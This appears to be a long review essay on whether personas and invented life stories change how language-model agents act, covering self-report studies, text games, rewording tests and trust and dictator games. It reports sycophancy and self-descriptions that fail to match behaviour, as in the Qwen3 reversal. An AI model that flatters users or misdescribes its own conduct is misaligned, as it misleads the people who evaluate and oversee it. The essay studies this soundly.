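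A later study tested 11 models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers predicted behaviour at an average of 0.40 over the honesty, sycophancy and card tasks. The best Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07 on the same tasks, so the earlier study's measure was indeed too coarse.

Then the researchers put the questions and the task in separate conversations, so the model could no longer see what it had said about itself. They also ran a version that used a character description instead of variations in settings.

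| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | no clear change |
| Social bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

The link between self-reports and sycophancy disappeared. The models' self-descriptions stayed fairly steady between the two set-ups, with a correlation of 0.59, but their behaviour did not (−0.02). For Qwen3-235B, the model that had looked most human in the first study, sycophancy in the two set-ups correlated at −0.96, meaning that the runs that gave in most after the questionnaire gave in least without it. Over all tasks, the link between this model's self-reports and its behaviour fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Kocielnik and colleagues explain that a model asked to evaluate a policy tends to adopt it, so the questionnaire had been working as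 a mild instruction.

Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link between reported traits and behavior across conversations, at 0.65 and 0.66. For social bias, the link was negative throughout. Models that reported a stronger intention to sort words without bias then sorted them in a more stereotyped way. The same reversal occurs in people who are trying hard to suppress a bias.

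The researchers chose 30 character descriptions as personas, varying in background, occupation and personality. With these personas, self-descriptions became more stable across conversations in 75% of model-task combinations. But where the link between self-reports and behavior had collapsed, it did not return in any model. Kocielnik and colleagues warn that developers who customize agents this way may get "confidently distinct self-reports without correspondingly distinct behavior".

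This is worrying for anyone who would check Mara's honesty by interviewing her. It is weaker evidence that a persona doesn't affect behaviour, because the study correlated what a model said with what it did. A persona could change an agent's choices substantially even if the agent described those choices inaccurately. The researchers also didn't pick the characters for their attitudes to flattery or risk, and a description of somebody's job gives a model little reason to treat a user's opinion differently.

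### Prompts that do move choices

Yeh and colleagues found a clear effect on a choice in the dictator game, in which a player divides $100 with a coworker and can keep all of it. They tested agreeableness, honesty-humility and emotionality. The last two come from HEXACO, a six-trait alternative to the Big Five in which honesty-humility covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed.

For each trait they wrote a "high" and a "low" description. Let A be the model's scores for each possible next word under the high description, and B its scores under the low one. The method picks words according to

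A + λ(A − B)

With λ at 0, the model follows the high description, and at −1 it follows the low one. Values above 0 or below −1 exaggerate the difference between them. The amount the model gave away correlated with λ at 0.74 for honesty-humility, 0.49 for agreeableness and −0.03 for emotionality. The three traits rank in the same order in human studies.

That pattern is hard to explain as a change of style. A high-emotionality character would presumably sound very different from a low one, yet the two gave away similar amounts. But the 0.74 isn't comparable with the 0.20 or 0.30 that psychologists find in people. Yeh and colleagues ran λ from −30 to +30 in steps of ten, so six of the seven settings were far beyond anything an ordinary prompt would produce. Exaggerating a difference thirtyfold is a good way to find the direction of its effect, but it gives much weaker evidence of how an agent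 would behave with the high description simply pasted into its prompt.

The descriptions also come close to stating the behavior being tested. The one for high honesty-humility includes the sentence "You never take advantage of others for their personal gain". A model given that sentence and $100 to split hardly needs to infer anything about character to choose a split.

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) kept the task the same and varied how closely the personas' wording matched the behaviour being measured. Its agents repeatedly chose a location under threat from a predator, and the researchers fitted a parameter, θ, to each agent's choices. A θ of 1 means the agent weighs risks by their expected value, and a lower θ means more caution. One set of personas stated the disposition directly, as in "You are a moderately risk-tolerant person". Another used statements in the style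 of the Big Five, and a third drew on the theory of planned behaviour.

All three wordings shifted risk tolerance in the intended direction. The correlation between the intended level and θ was 0.92 to 0.93 for the two more specific wordings and 0.88 for the Big Five style. However, the Big Five personas covered a narrower range, with θ running from 0.07 to 0.92, compared with 0.00 to 1.35 for the others. Even the most risk-tolerant of them were still risk-averse. The Big Five personas also unintentionally changed how fast the agents learned and how far they generalized from one location to another.

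This is the best evidence against a general claim that assigned traits stop at self-description. It is also hard to reconcile with the card game in *The Personality Illusion*, where a persona for self-regulation did not change risk-taking. Differences in study design may explain much of the discrepancy. The predator study ran 50 agents per persona for at least 120 trials, while the card game recorded a single number from each run. Averaging may bring out traits in agents as it does in people. The predator study also compared several levels of a trait directly about risk, whereas self-regulation is only indirectly related to risk.

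### Recovering a person from a life story

Wigler, Tsfasman and Hrkalovic (2026), in *Stories of Your Life as Others*, object that *The Personality Illusion* tested only one-sentence personas. They cite the interviews of Kang and colleagues to suggest that the illusion may come from prompts with little detail and might fade with more detailed ones. Their own study used long prompts based on real people.

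The study began with 290 people who had taken the HEXACO questionnaire. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each person's scores, together with some facts about the person, into a portrait of about 1,000 words. GPT-4.1 then played that person through a 24-turn life-story interview of about 8,000 words. Finally, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which saw only the interview, filled in the questionnaire for the narrator. Its scores correlated with the real person's at an average of 0.75. For comparison, when people retake a longer version of the test 13 days later, their two sets of scores correlate at about 0.89.

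The stories didn't simply repeat the questionnaire. A search of some 2.3 million words found no sentence that closely copied an item. Even with the biographical facts removed from the portraits, two other models could match a story to the right portrait out of five about 79% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

A correlation can hide an error that shifts every score equally, though, and these results contained one. With no portrait to follow, three of the models rated themselves 5.0 out of 5 on honesty-humility, while the human average was 3.43. The portraits counteracted most of this default but not all of it, and writing them had already raised honesty-humility by half a point. The method can therefore rank a dishonest character below an honest one and still make both too honest. A developer who gave Mara a dishonest colleague as a control might find the colleague more honest than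 intended.

Wigler and colleagues also compared the stories with three-minute conversations between the participants and other people, recorded for an earlier project. No model took part in these conversations. Nine of ten features, such as vulnerability and warmth, correlated between the story and the real person's conversation, at 0.13 to 0.27, but humour did not. The correlations are small, and some of the overlap may be circular, because the model that wrote the portraits took its biographical facts from transcripts of the same conversations.

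A long story contains enough information for a model to work out what its narrator is like, which is the important finding for invented autobiographies. Without that information, Mara's story could hardly affect anything beyond the situations it describes. But the models in this study only wrote and read. None had to split money, resist a user or approve an invoice, so the objection to *The Personality Illusion*, though reasonable, is still untested.

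One result suggests that recognizing a character's traits and portraying them are separate skills. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strongest of the three scorers, but when it wrote the stories, other models recovered the profiles at only 0.65, compared with about 0.73 for stories by GPT-4.1. Wigler and colleagues, like Kang, suspect that assistant training is responsible, though they think it leaves a model's ability to recognize characters intact.

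### Knowing which action fits a value

The values that models report also match their choices only weakly. For *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had language models write actions that expressed ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. Ten models then chose among four actions at a time, each expressing a different value, and also filled in a standard values questionnaire. Their choices and questionnaire answers correlated at 0.32, compared with 0.41 for 47 people who did the same, so the models were only slightly less consistent than the people.

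The models made almost identical choices, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between models, and the average human choices correlated with the average model's at 0.99. This makes it doubtful that the test measured only values. If nearly everyone prefers the same options, some of those options are probably better advice, and a questionnaire about values wouldn't predict choices made for that reason.

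A second experiment is more relevant to personas. When told to pick the action that best reflected a given value, four of the models were right 88.7% of the time on average. They did slightly worse when told to act as a person who strongly holds that value. Gemini had the largest average drop, at 3.9%. Huang and colleagues call this "role-play resistance" and stress the decline, but the models' remaining accuracy seems at least as important. A model playing someone who prizes security still picked the option expressing that value around 85% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Naming a value evidently changes which action a model selects, at least when one of four options has been written to express it.

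More reasoning doesn't reliably close the gap between what models profess and what they do. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tested 4,941 scenarios in which models stated their values, reasoned about a case and then wrote what they would say. The dialogue often failed to follow the values even after explicit reasoning, and checking and rewriting the finished dialogue helped more than intervening in the reasoning. Training can reduce at least one kind of inconsistency. In a game described in *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025), an untuned model almost always attacked the target it had just rated most likely to be secured. Fine-tuning on a small sample of human players cut the rate of such attacks by more than half. The attacks may reflect a failure to understand the game more than they reflect the model's values.

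The size of the gap also depends on how the experimenter asks. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared forced choices with questions that allowed a neutral answer. When models could answer neutrally about their general values, their stated values agreed much better with their later forced choices. When they could also answer neutrally about concrete cases, many kept answering that it depends, and agreement fell to around zero or below. An agent doing the accounts can't choose "it depends", which is a reason to prefer tests like those in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), where models must carry out the tasks they choose.

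A model can have stable dispositions that its self-reports don't reveal. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) looked for traits in records of agents at work, keeping only features that were consistent across tasks. The traits it found were almost unrelated to the models' answers on Big Five questionnaires, with an average absolute correlation of 0.11. Extraversion and a behavioral trait called "energetic", which should be related, correlated at 0.07.

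### What the conflict turns on

Model size explains less than the first results suggested. In *The Personality Illusion*, larger models came closer to human patterns, but the closest one lost its consistency in the follow-up when it could no longer see its own answers. Two models stayed consistent under that condition, including Claude 4.5 Haiku, which is from the smallest tier of Anthropic's range. How a developer trained a model may matter as much as its size.

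Whether an agent is given a trait label or a life story could matter a great deal, but these experiments can't show whether it does. The studies that scored choices used labels, short descriptions or lists of sentences, and the one that used long life stories scored only text. To find out, an experimenter would have to give some agents the word "honest" and others Mara's full story, then count how many bad invoices each group reported.

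The factor with the most support is how directly the description names the action. General adjectives barely affected sycophancy or the card game. Broad statements about personality changed risk-taking over a limited range and had side effects, while a plain statement about risk had a larger effect with fewer side effects. A sentence against taking advantage of others was associated with generous gifts. This pattern is partly expected of a model trained to follow instructions, because a description resembles an order more closely when it is more specific about the act. An agent told that it always reports fraud will probably do so, but its developer will learn very little about its character from that.

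Mara reports a fraud in her story, so if her agent flags a false invoice, it may only be copying the plot. The experimenter could check by cutting that scene and keeping the rest of her life, including whatever made her someone who would report fraud. Any increase in reporting that remained would have to come from something the agent had inferred about her.

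## Whether the trait carries over to a new task or wording

Suppose the agent with Mara's story flags more false invoices than the control, even without the scene in which she reports the fraud. That result wouldn't show whether the agent would be honest with a customer in a phone shop, or whether the effect would persist if the prompt were reworded. Researchers have tested both kinds of change, though with personas much shorter than a life story.

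### One puzzle told as three stories

An agent may behave differently when diagnosing a patient than when repairing a computer simply because the two tasks require different information and actions. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) avoided this problem in *The Story Shapes the Agent* by writing three text games with the same structure. The agent plays a student tracing a disease outbreak on an island, a support engineer with an urgent computer fault, or a detective hunting for a stolen diamond in a Victorian mansion. Each game has four stages, from identifying the kind of problem to resolving it. On each turn, the agent can read a document, talk to a character, run a test or move, but it can use each source only once per stage.

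Each of the ten personas was a learning style, described in about 80 words that stayed the same in every game. One "strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion", while another concentrates on the big picture and skims the details. The researchers ran each persona on Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS, in 1,890 sessions altogether. All three models are well behind today's best.

The story accounted for 5 to 31 times as much variance in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. GPT-4o spent 58% of its actions reading in the computer game and 24% in the disease game. It spent 6% of its actions talking in the computer game and 29% in the disease game. The other two models showed the same pattern.

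Wang and colleagues call these habits "narrative priors" and trace them to stereotypes in the training text, where doctors consult, engineers look things up and detectives examine evidence. They predicted that a fourth game, set in a kitchen, would produce more talking than the average of the first three, and it did (21% versus 18%). When they replaced the names of the actions with meaningless codes, none of GPT-4o's habits weakened, so the setting must have produced them. Reading more was associated with success in the computer game, but for GPT-4o, talking more in the disease game was associated with failure.

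The 5-to-31 ratio is weaker evidence against personas than it seems. A situation can strongly affect behavior without shrinking the difference between an agent with the persona and a control. Everybody reads more in a library than at a party, but bookish people may still read more than others in both. The ratio also depends on which stories and personas the researchers chose. The ten learning styles used as personas may be more alike than stories about an epidemic and a help desk.

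Personas had a large effect within a single game, accounting for as much as 64% of the variance in behaviour in the computer game. In the disease game, Llama's success rate ranged from 0% with some personas to 100% with others.

### Recognising a persona in another game

Wang and colleagues then trained a classifier to identify which of the ten personas produced a session. It used 16 measures of behaviour, such as the share of actions spent talking and the number of places visited. When trained and tested on the same game, it was right 31.9% of the time, against 10% for random guessing. When trained on one game and tested on another, it was right 10.4% of the time.

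This low score doesn't establish that nothing recognisable about a persona carries over. In four of the six pairings of games, the classifier gave most sessions the same label, that of the conversational persona, and a program that always gives one of ten equally common labels scores 10% whatever the agents do. After training on the computer game, the classifier put that label on 97% of the disease sessions, probably because it hadn't adjusted for how much agents talk in each game. Hardly anyone except the conversationalist talks much in the computer game, while nearly everyone does in the disease game.

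The researchers' Behavioural Consistency Index (BCI) does adjust for it. For persona p in game g, they convert each measure f to

b̂ = (b − μ) / σ

where b is the persona's average on that measure, μ is the average in that game and σ is the standard deviation. The index is the average correlation between the persona's converted profiles over the three pairs of games:

BCI(p) = ⅓ × [corr(disease, computer) + corr(disease, theft) + corr(computer, theft)]

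For example, suppose agents in the disease game spend an average of 40% of their actions talking, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A persona that talks 50% of the time scores +1. Suppose the average in the computer game is 6%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. A persona that talks 10% of the time there also scores +1, although it talks far less than it did in the disease game.

Suppose there are only three measures, for talking, reading and testing. The persona scores (+1, −1, 0) in the disease game, (+1, 0, −1) in the computer game and (+1, −1, 0) in the theft game. The correlations between pairs of games are 0.5, 1 and 0.5, so the BCI is 0.67. If the persona had talked less and read more than average in the theft game, scoring (−1, +1, 0), the correlations would be 0.5, −1 and −0.5, and the BCI would be −0.33.

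When the researchers shuffled the persona labels at random, only 5% of the resulting scores were above 0.33, so a score should exceed 0.33 to count as evidence that a trait carries over. With Llama, at least five of the ten personas exceeded it, and the conversational one reached 0.80. With GPT-4o none did, and the highest score was 0.28. Llama's personas therefore carried over fairly well, even though the classifier recognised them across games only about 11% of the time. Whether a trait carries over seems to depend on the model at least as much as on the description.

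### Phrases that name an action

Wang and colleagues attribute the differences between personas to "behavioural anchors". An anchor is a measure on which a persona differs from the average by more than 0.3 standard deviations, in the same direction, in every game. They trace anchors to phrases such as "prefers learning through conversation", which describe something the agent can do in all three games. "High-level thinking" doesn't correspond to any available action, and the big-picture persona had no anchors with Llama.

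The number of anchors accounted for 65% of the variance in BCI, but the two quantities measure nearly the same thing. A persona that departs from the average in the same direction in every game will almost automatically have correlated profiles.

Changing the wording is a better test. The researchers rewrote the conversational persona so that it valued "collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making", and ran each version 63 times on GPT-4o. The persona's BCI fell from 0.22 with the original wording to 0.01 with the new wording.

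The 95% drop needs careful interpretation because the original score of 0.22 was already below the 0.33 that chance can produce, and most of the drop came from one pair of games. More importantly, the rewritten persona still talked more than average in all three games, by 0.12 to 0.34 standard deviations, compared with 0.31 to 0.88 for the original, so about a third of the extra talking remained. The rewrite's jargon is so obscure that a person might not know what to do with it, and this may have caused some of the loss.

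A second rewrite, of a persona who wants to cover every source, lowered the BCI from 0.86 to 0.37. This supports the same conclusion, but the 0.86 is hard to reconcile with the main analysis, where the same persona scored about zero on GPT-4o.

Including action words in a persona's description isn't enough to make an agent consistent. One persona has four in its description but ranked ninth out of ten for consistency, because those words apply to every action and so don't favour any one of them. The quick, intuitive persona came second, although its description has none of the action words on the researchers' list.

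In Mara's story, an anchor might be "Mara never signed off a payment until she had rung the warehouse". An accounts agent that can make calls can do the same. But the phone shop has no warehouse to ring, and the agent there might sell the repaired phone just as it would have without the story. "Mara told people what was wrong with a thing before they asked" describes something the agent can do in both settings, so it is a better anchor for a developer who wants the trait to carry over.

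But without Mara's name, the sentence is a rule to tell people what is wrong before they ask. The agent may be following it as it would a company policy, and a rule covers only the acts it names. An honest character should also be reluctant to pad a timesheet or write a misleading reference, even if the story mentions neither.

Even when agents were told explicitly how to act, their behavior depended on the setting. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to spend at least 60% of its actions on one of reading, talking or testing. The chosen action became more common in eight of nine combinations of instruction and game, but its share varied by 17 to 27 percentage points between games. The instruction to test had no effect in the theft game, where the agents already ran more tests than in the other games. So an anchor that works like an instruction would also have a stronger effect in some settings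 than in others.

### The same character with the action words removed

If anchors explained everything, a persona described only by its temperament should have very little effect. Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Consistent but Biased*, tested this with newer models by describing the same characters first as rules of conduct and then as traits. In their simulated surgical department, seven agents discussed 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck, and the agent chairing the discussion then decided whether to operate at once.

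The rules version of the autocratic persona told the chair to decide quickly and dismiss objections. The trait version described someone whose self-esteem depends on being right, and the researchers barred words such as "surgery", "test", "delay" and "family" from it. Without a persona, the chair chose to operate at once in 57% of runs. The autocratic chair did so in 93% of runs with rules and 77.5% with traits alone. An avoidant chair, anxious about blame, did so in 2% with rules and 15% with traits. Measured as the change from the no-persona rate, the traits had 57% of the effect of the rules for the autocratic chair and 76% for the avoidant one.

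This partly answers the 95% result, since most of the effect on the main decision remained when the prompt didn't mention the available actions. It doesn't show that the effect carries over to other tasks, because the study used only one. The trait version also still hinted at a quick decision, because it described the autocratic chair as inclined to stop weighing evidence after forming a view. The researchers changed the deputy's prompt along with the chair's, so the results can't be attributed to the chair alone.

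The traits failed to reproduce some of the behaviour in the rules, specifically things that a good doctor shouldn't do. The avoidant chair pushed the decision onto the patient's family in 78% of runs with rules but only 7.5% with traits, even though the trait description said that it liked to spread responsibility. The autocratic chair dropped its backup plans when it had rules but never when it had only traits. Bai and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models' safety training suppresses such behaviour. If the same is true for auditors, Mara's temperament might make an agent check more invoices without making it go over a manager's head, which is what Mara did.

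### What rewording costs

A developer may also keep the task and rewrite the prompt. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured how much a persona's effect changes when that happens. They gave models a one-sentence persona, such as "A core value that guides your choices is fairness", and a question with two possible answers, A and B. The model's log odds for A are

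z = log P(A) − log P(B)

and the persona effect is the difference in z between two prompts that differ in a single attribute. Suppose the model chooses A with a probability of 60% when the persona is cautious and 80% when the persona likes risk. The log odds are log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 and log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so the effect of risk tolerance on this question is 0.98.

The study covered 57 attributes, from age and occupation to values and coping habits, and seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each pair consisted of a base model and the same model after further training. The researchers used 181 questions to estimate a "gain" for each attribute and type of question. Multiplying the base model's effect by the gain gives the trained model's effect, so if an effect of 0.5 becomes 1.0, the gain is 2. They then predicted the effects on 45 new questions.

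Separate gains predicted the new questions better than a single gain in six of the seven model pairs, though the advantage was statistically secure in only two. The clearest improvement was in OLMo-3, where separate gains reduced the squared error by about 8%. But when Zhou and colleagues took the pattern of gains from another pair and adjusted only its overall strength, it predicted worse than a single gain in 40 of 42 cases. They describe this as "predictable without being portable". A persona can affect unseen questions in a regular way that is still specific to the model and the prompt.

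For the rewording test, the researchers changed the template so that the model had to choose on behalf of a respondent described in the third person. The simplest version of the test uses only the trained models. It takes the effects measured with the old wording as predictions of the effects with the new one, and scores them by

Q² = 1 − (squared prediction error) / (squared size of the actual effects)

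A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means doing no better than predicting that personas have no effect. The last column shows results when the wording stayed the same and only the four worked examples in the prompt changed.

| Model | New wording, old effects reused | New wording, old effects rescaled once | New examples, old effects reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.685 | 0.715 | 0.750 |
| OLMo-3 | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.702 |
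| Qwen2.5 | 0.730 | 0.792 | 0.826 |
| Qwen3 | 0.279 | 0.810 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.751 | 0.762 | 0.774 |
| Tülu 3 | 0.806 | 0.816 | 0.800 |

In five of the six models, the personas' effects before rewording predicted their effects afterward well. For Qwen3, the predictions were as good as for the other models once the earlier effects were all multiplied by a single number. Rewording changed how strongly Qwen3 responded to personas overall but mostly preserved the relative sizes of their effects.

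Zhou and colleagues stress the problems that rewording causes, and these are real. In all six models, measuring each attribute's effect again worked better than reusing the old measurements. But it raised Q² by only 0.015 to 0.046 over rescaling the old measurements once. In these models, at least, rewording distorted a trait's effects much more than it erased them.

Other changes did less harm. When only the examples changed, remeasuring improved on rescaling by 0.007 to 0.021. The researchers also moved 16 psychological traits, values and emotional habits between personas from five countries. In all five models tested, the pattern of gains from one country remained useful in the others.

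A small check on a more capable model gave a similar result. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026), a study of how models give interpersonal advice, added a very small piece of biography, "who grew up using that language", to the line "You are a native speaker" of some language. With Claude Opus 4.6 and a small Gemma model, the main differences kept their direction but changed in size.

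Incidental details are more of a worry. *Principled Personas* (2025) reports that adding irrelevant attributes to a persona, such as a name or a colour, often made models worse at their tasks, including the largest models tested. An invented autobiography consists largely of such details. The study measured task performance, not whether the details also disturb a character's values. Its result is still a good reason to give the control auditor as many incidental details as Mara has, such as childhood pets and street names.

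### One sentence inside a long profile

Neither the three games nor the 57 attributes involved a full life story. Zhou and colleagues came closest in a further experiment, where they took long synthetic profiles of up to about 3,800 tokens and either inserted one sentence about a trait or replaced one existing detail. In base models, the change had only 2–10% of the effect it had on its own.

A developer who tests the sentence "Mara valued honesty" by itself and then puts it in a ten-page account of her life may find that it has almost no effect there. The ten pages as a whole could still have a substantial effect. The experiment changed one line and kept the rest of the profile fixed, and the rest may already have settled most of the answers. A well-written life would show her honesty in many scenes. The researchers couldn't tell whether the line had less effect because of the length of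 the text, the line's position or the meaning of the other details. Some effects were so small that the numerical precision of the computation changed the results.

All these personas were also in the prompt, and behaviour that developers train into a model's weights may spread to new contexts quite differently.

### Whether people do any better

People's behavior also varies from one situation to another. When psychologists record how people are behaving at many moments, only about 18–33% of the variance in Big Five traits is between people, and the rest is within the same person, according to figures cited in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*. Whole Trait Theory accounts for this by treating a trait as a distribution of momentary states, so an extravert may often be quiet, but less often than other people.

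In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) apply the theory to language models. They gave agents short lists of adjectives, such as "kind, cooperative, compassionate", and put them in four kinds of conversation. Agreeableness carried over well between the two kinds that involved decisions. In a dispute over a refund, agreeable agents eventually gave up more than 40% of what they had asked for, while disagreeable ones mostly gave up less than 10%. When two agents had to agree on which artworks to save from a fire, the agreeable ones again moved further from their original ranking. But "cooperative" nearly names the behaviour in both tasks, so it may have worked as an anchor.

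Extraversion had a less consistent effect. Extraverted agents reached agreement about the artworks more often than introverted ones (80% against 40%) but about the refund less often (10% against 20%). Han and colleagues regard such shifts as coherent adjustments to the situation, like those people make, though they accept that more work is needed to show that the adjustments serve the same purpose. Every agreement rate in the study is a multiple of 10%, which suggests about ten conversations for each persona. If so, the refund results differ by only one conversation, which is too little evidence to support much either way.

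The comparison with people is fair, but "adaptation" can excuse any result after the fact. Human behavior varies in a more orderly way. Someone who is blunt with her boss and gentle with her children will usually still be so next month. An experimenter can test Mara's agent for the same consistency by writing down in advance where her honesty should be strongest, then running each setting many times. If the agent reliably flags invoices and reliably hides the phone's repair, it has at most a local trait of the kind that Doris allows. If it admits the repair more often than the control in one batch and less often in the next, though nothing in the shop has changed, the difference between batches is not adaptation.

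## What happens when the payoffs change

An agent can sound like Mara without giving anything up, but Mara lost a job because she was honest. An experimenter can therefore learn a lot by keeping the character fixed and changing the payoff for each choice.

Economists have standard games for testing how players respond to changes in payoffs. A payoff is the amount, in money or points, that a player gets from an outcome. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player could gain by changing only their own choice. An agent that turns down the option with the higher payoff has either accepted less to stay in character or failed to understand the payoffs.

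### Life stories with ten dollars to divide

The closest test of invented autobiographies is *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*. The researchers gave base models the interview-style life stories described earlier, then ran them through two games that political scientists had already played with American Democrats and Republicans. In the dictator game, a player divides $10 with a stranger, knowing only the stranger's party. In the trust game, the experimenter triples whatever the player sends, and the stranger may send some of it back. The researchers matched the life stories to the real participants by demographics, as in Anthology, and gave the agents the same instructions the participants had received.

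The partisan gap is how much more players gave to a member of their own party than to an opponent. In a dictator game that Sam Whitt and colleagues ran in 2019, the gap among people averaged $2.40. Mistral-Small's gap was $2.38 with life stories and $1.96 with demographic questions and answers. In a 2014 game by Shanto Iyengar and Sean Westwood, the gap was $0.67 for people, while Mistral-Small's was $0.72 with life stories and $0.47 with the questions and answers. The stories did most to bring the model closer to the human result for the 2014 Republicans, whose gap was $0.65. Mistral-Small's gap for that group was $0.58 with stories and $0.11 to $0.30 with three kinds of short description.

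The agents matched people less well in other respects. In the 2014 game, they gave both friends and opponents roughly 55 to 80 cents more than people did. In the 2019 trust game, human Democrats had a gap of $2.11. Agents given a short biography assembled from labels came much closer to that gap ($2.20) than agents given a life story ($1.49).

Much of the partisanship depended on two additions to the life stories. The prompts behind all these figures also stated the year and repeated the player's identity and party during the game. With the life story alone, the 2019 dictator gap fell to $1.14, and the gap among the 2014 Republicans disappeared. The stories did contribute something of their own, since the short descriptions had the same additions.

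The stake was $10 or ten raffle tickets throughout, so the study mainly tested framing. The researchers recombined the instructions, years and participants of the two dictator studies. Switching from the 2014 instructions to the 2019 ones, which left the payoffs unchanged, widened the simulated gap by $1.18, about three times the $0.40 effect of changing the year. Changing the participants had almost no effect. The later instructions repeat the recipient's party in bold at the end. This sensitivity to wording isn't necessarily a fault in the simulation, because the same wording may have influenced the human players too.

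Whitt and colleagues ran a dictator game and a trust game in 2019, and senders could get money back only in the trust game. Averaged over the four pairings of sender's and recipient's party, people sent almost the same amount in both, $3.83 and $3.85. Mistral-Small's agents sent $3.62 in the dictator game and $4.12 in the trust game, and most of the increase went to political opponents. So agents with life stories can respond to a change in payoffs, and in this case they responded more than people did. The two sets of instructions also differ in wording, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

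Partisanship is a convenient value to simulate because it is often profitable. A player who gives less to an opponent keeps the difference. Mara's honesty has to hold even when it leaves her poorer, and these games provide little evidence about whether it would.

### Four roles and a table of payoffs

*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) tests agents whose characters conflict with their payoffs. Four agents played an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a group of citizens. Each had two options, such as polluting or producing cleanly, and chose without seeing what the others did. In 41 of the 53 scenarios, all four taking the green option was an equilibrium. In the other 12, the equilibrium was for all four to take the selfish option, an outcome known as the tragedy of the commons. In a debt crisis, for example, polluting earned the industrialist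 between 9.5 and 15 points, depending on what the others did, while clean production earned at most 3.

The researchers varied whether the agents had a persona, which was a description of a sentence or two, and whether they saw the full table of payoffs or only a story about the situation. They ran each scenario five times on four open models. These are the shares of runs that reached the selfish equilibrium in the 12 scenarios where it paid:

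| Model | Persona, payoffs hidden | Persona, payoffs shown | No persona, payoffs hidden | No persona, payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.7% | 0% | 6.7% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that personas suppress payoff-driven behaviour. The contrast is large for the Qwen models, but several details make it hard to interpret.

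The zeros may understate how much the payoff table influenced agents with personas. A run counts as reaching the selfish equilibrium only if all four agents take the selfish option, so one activist who campaigns is enough to produce a zero. Individual agents could still respond to the payoffs. In one printed example, a Qwen industrialist with a persona saw payoffs of 15 and 14 for polluting and chose to pollute. In another, where the payoffs were hidden, the industrialist chose clean production, citing long-term sustainability.

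Removing the persona also changed the agent's instructions. An agent without a persona was told that it was a player in a strategic game and should "choose an action based on the payoff information provided". That instruction may explain some of the jump to 65% and 90%.

The Qwen models without personas did not follow the payoffs reliably either. In the 41 scenarios where the green options formed an equilibrium, showing the payoff table to Qwen2.5-32B without a persona cut its rate of reaching equilibrium from 96.1% to 16.6%. Mistral-7B's rate fell from 98.0% to 50.2%. An agent that understood the table should have done well in both kinds of scenario. Perhaps the words "strategic game" led the models to act like ruthless competitors, in which case they too were playing a role instead of following the payoffs.

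The industrialist's persona also fits poorly with the paper's title. The persona includes a preference for "profitability and flexibility", though it also includes a warning that scandals could bring harsh regulation. An industrialist who produces cleanly at a heavy loss during a debt crisis is following neither the payoffs nor much of that description. The preference for green options may have come from the model itself.

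The results also depended on how the researchers phrased the personas. Across seven versions, the same scenario produced an average of 2.2 to 2.4 different outcomes, and sometimes as many as five. One version told the agents to maximize their payoff and to use the persona "only for stylistic reasoning", which amounts to treating it as a surface style. Testing that instruction separately against the other six versions would show how easily a developer can stop a persona from influencing choices while keeping its voice.

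### Selfish and unselfish players

A selfish character is a useful test because selfishness should respond to incentives more than any other trait. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard play trust games with a selfish persona, an unselfish persona or no persona. They ran the games between November 2023 and January 2024, so all three models are now very old.

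The sender started with 12 points and could pass on 0, 4, 8 or 12 of them, and whatever was passed on tripled. In a single round, a selfish receiver has no reason to return anything. Over six rounds with the same partner, even a selfish receiver should return something early to encourage the sender to keep sending. People who had been stingy in a separate dictator game behaved this way, returning 18% in the single round and 28% in the first of six. ChatGPT-4's selfish receiver also returned more, going from 7% to 19%. Claude's returned nothing in either game, and Bard's returned less, dropping from 17% to 9%.

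Claude's selfish sender behaved even more strangely. It sent 20% of its points in the single-round game and 66% in the first round of the six-round game, but only 18% in a version where the roll of a die could end the game early. The chance of an early end made a long partnership less likely, but it gave a self-interested sender no reason to send less than in a game certain to end after one round.

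Changing the persona had 2 to 2.5 times the effect of changing the model, and changing the game had almost no effect on how much receivers returned. As with the three text games in the previous section, these ratios depend on which personas and games the researchers picked. Adjusting to the partner's behavior would be a better sign that an agent is taking the stakes into account. When a receiver returned 10% more, human senders increased their next transfer by about 14%, and selfish and unselfish people did so at nearly the same rate. ChatGPT-4 showed this tendency more consistently with a persona than without one, but only about a tenth as strongly as humans did.

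The method partly explains the weak response. Each model played against itself, with 30 single-round games or five longer ones in each request. It wrote both players' moves, so it had no partner whose trust it could lose.

### A firm value or a script?

An agent that ignores a payoff may be holding firmly to a value, like a person who wouldn't sign a false account at any price. It may also be writing what an activist or an honest auditor typically does, without taking the sums into account. These look the same at any single payoff, so the useful evidence comes from studies that vary the payoff.

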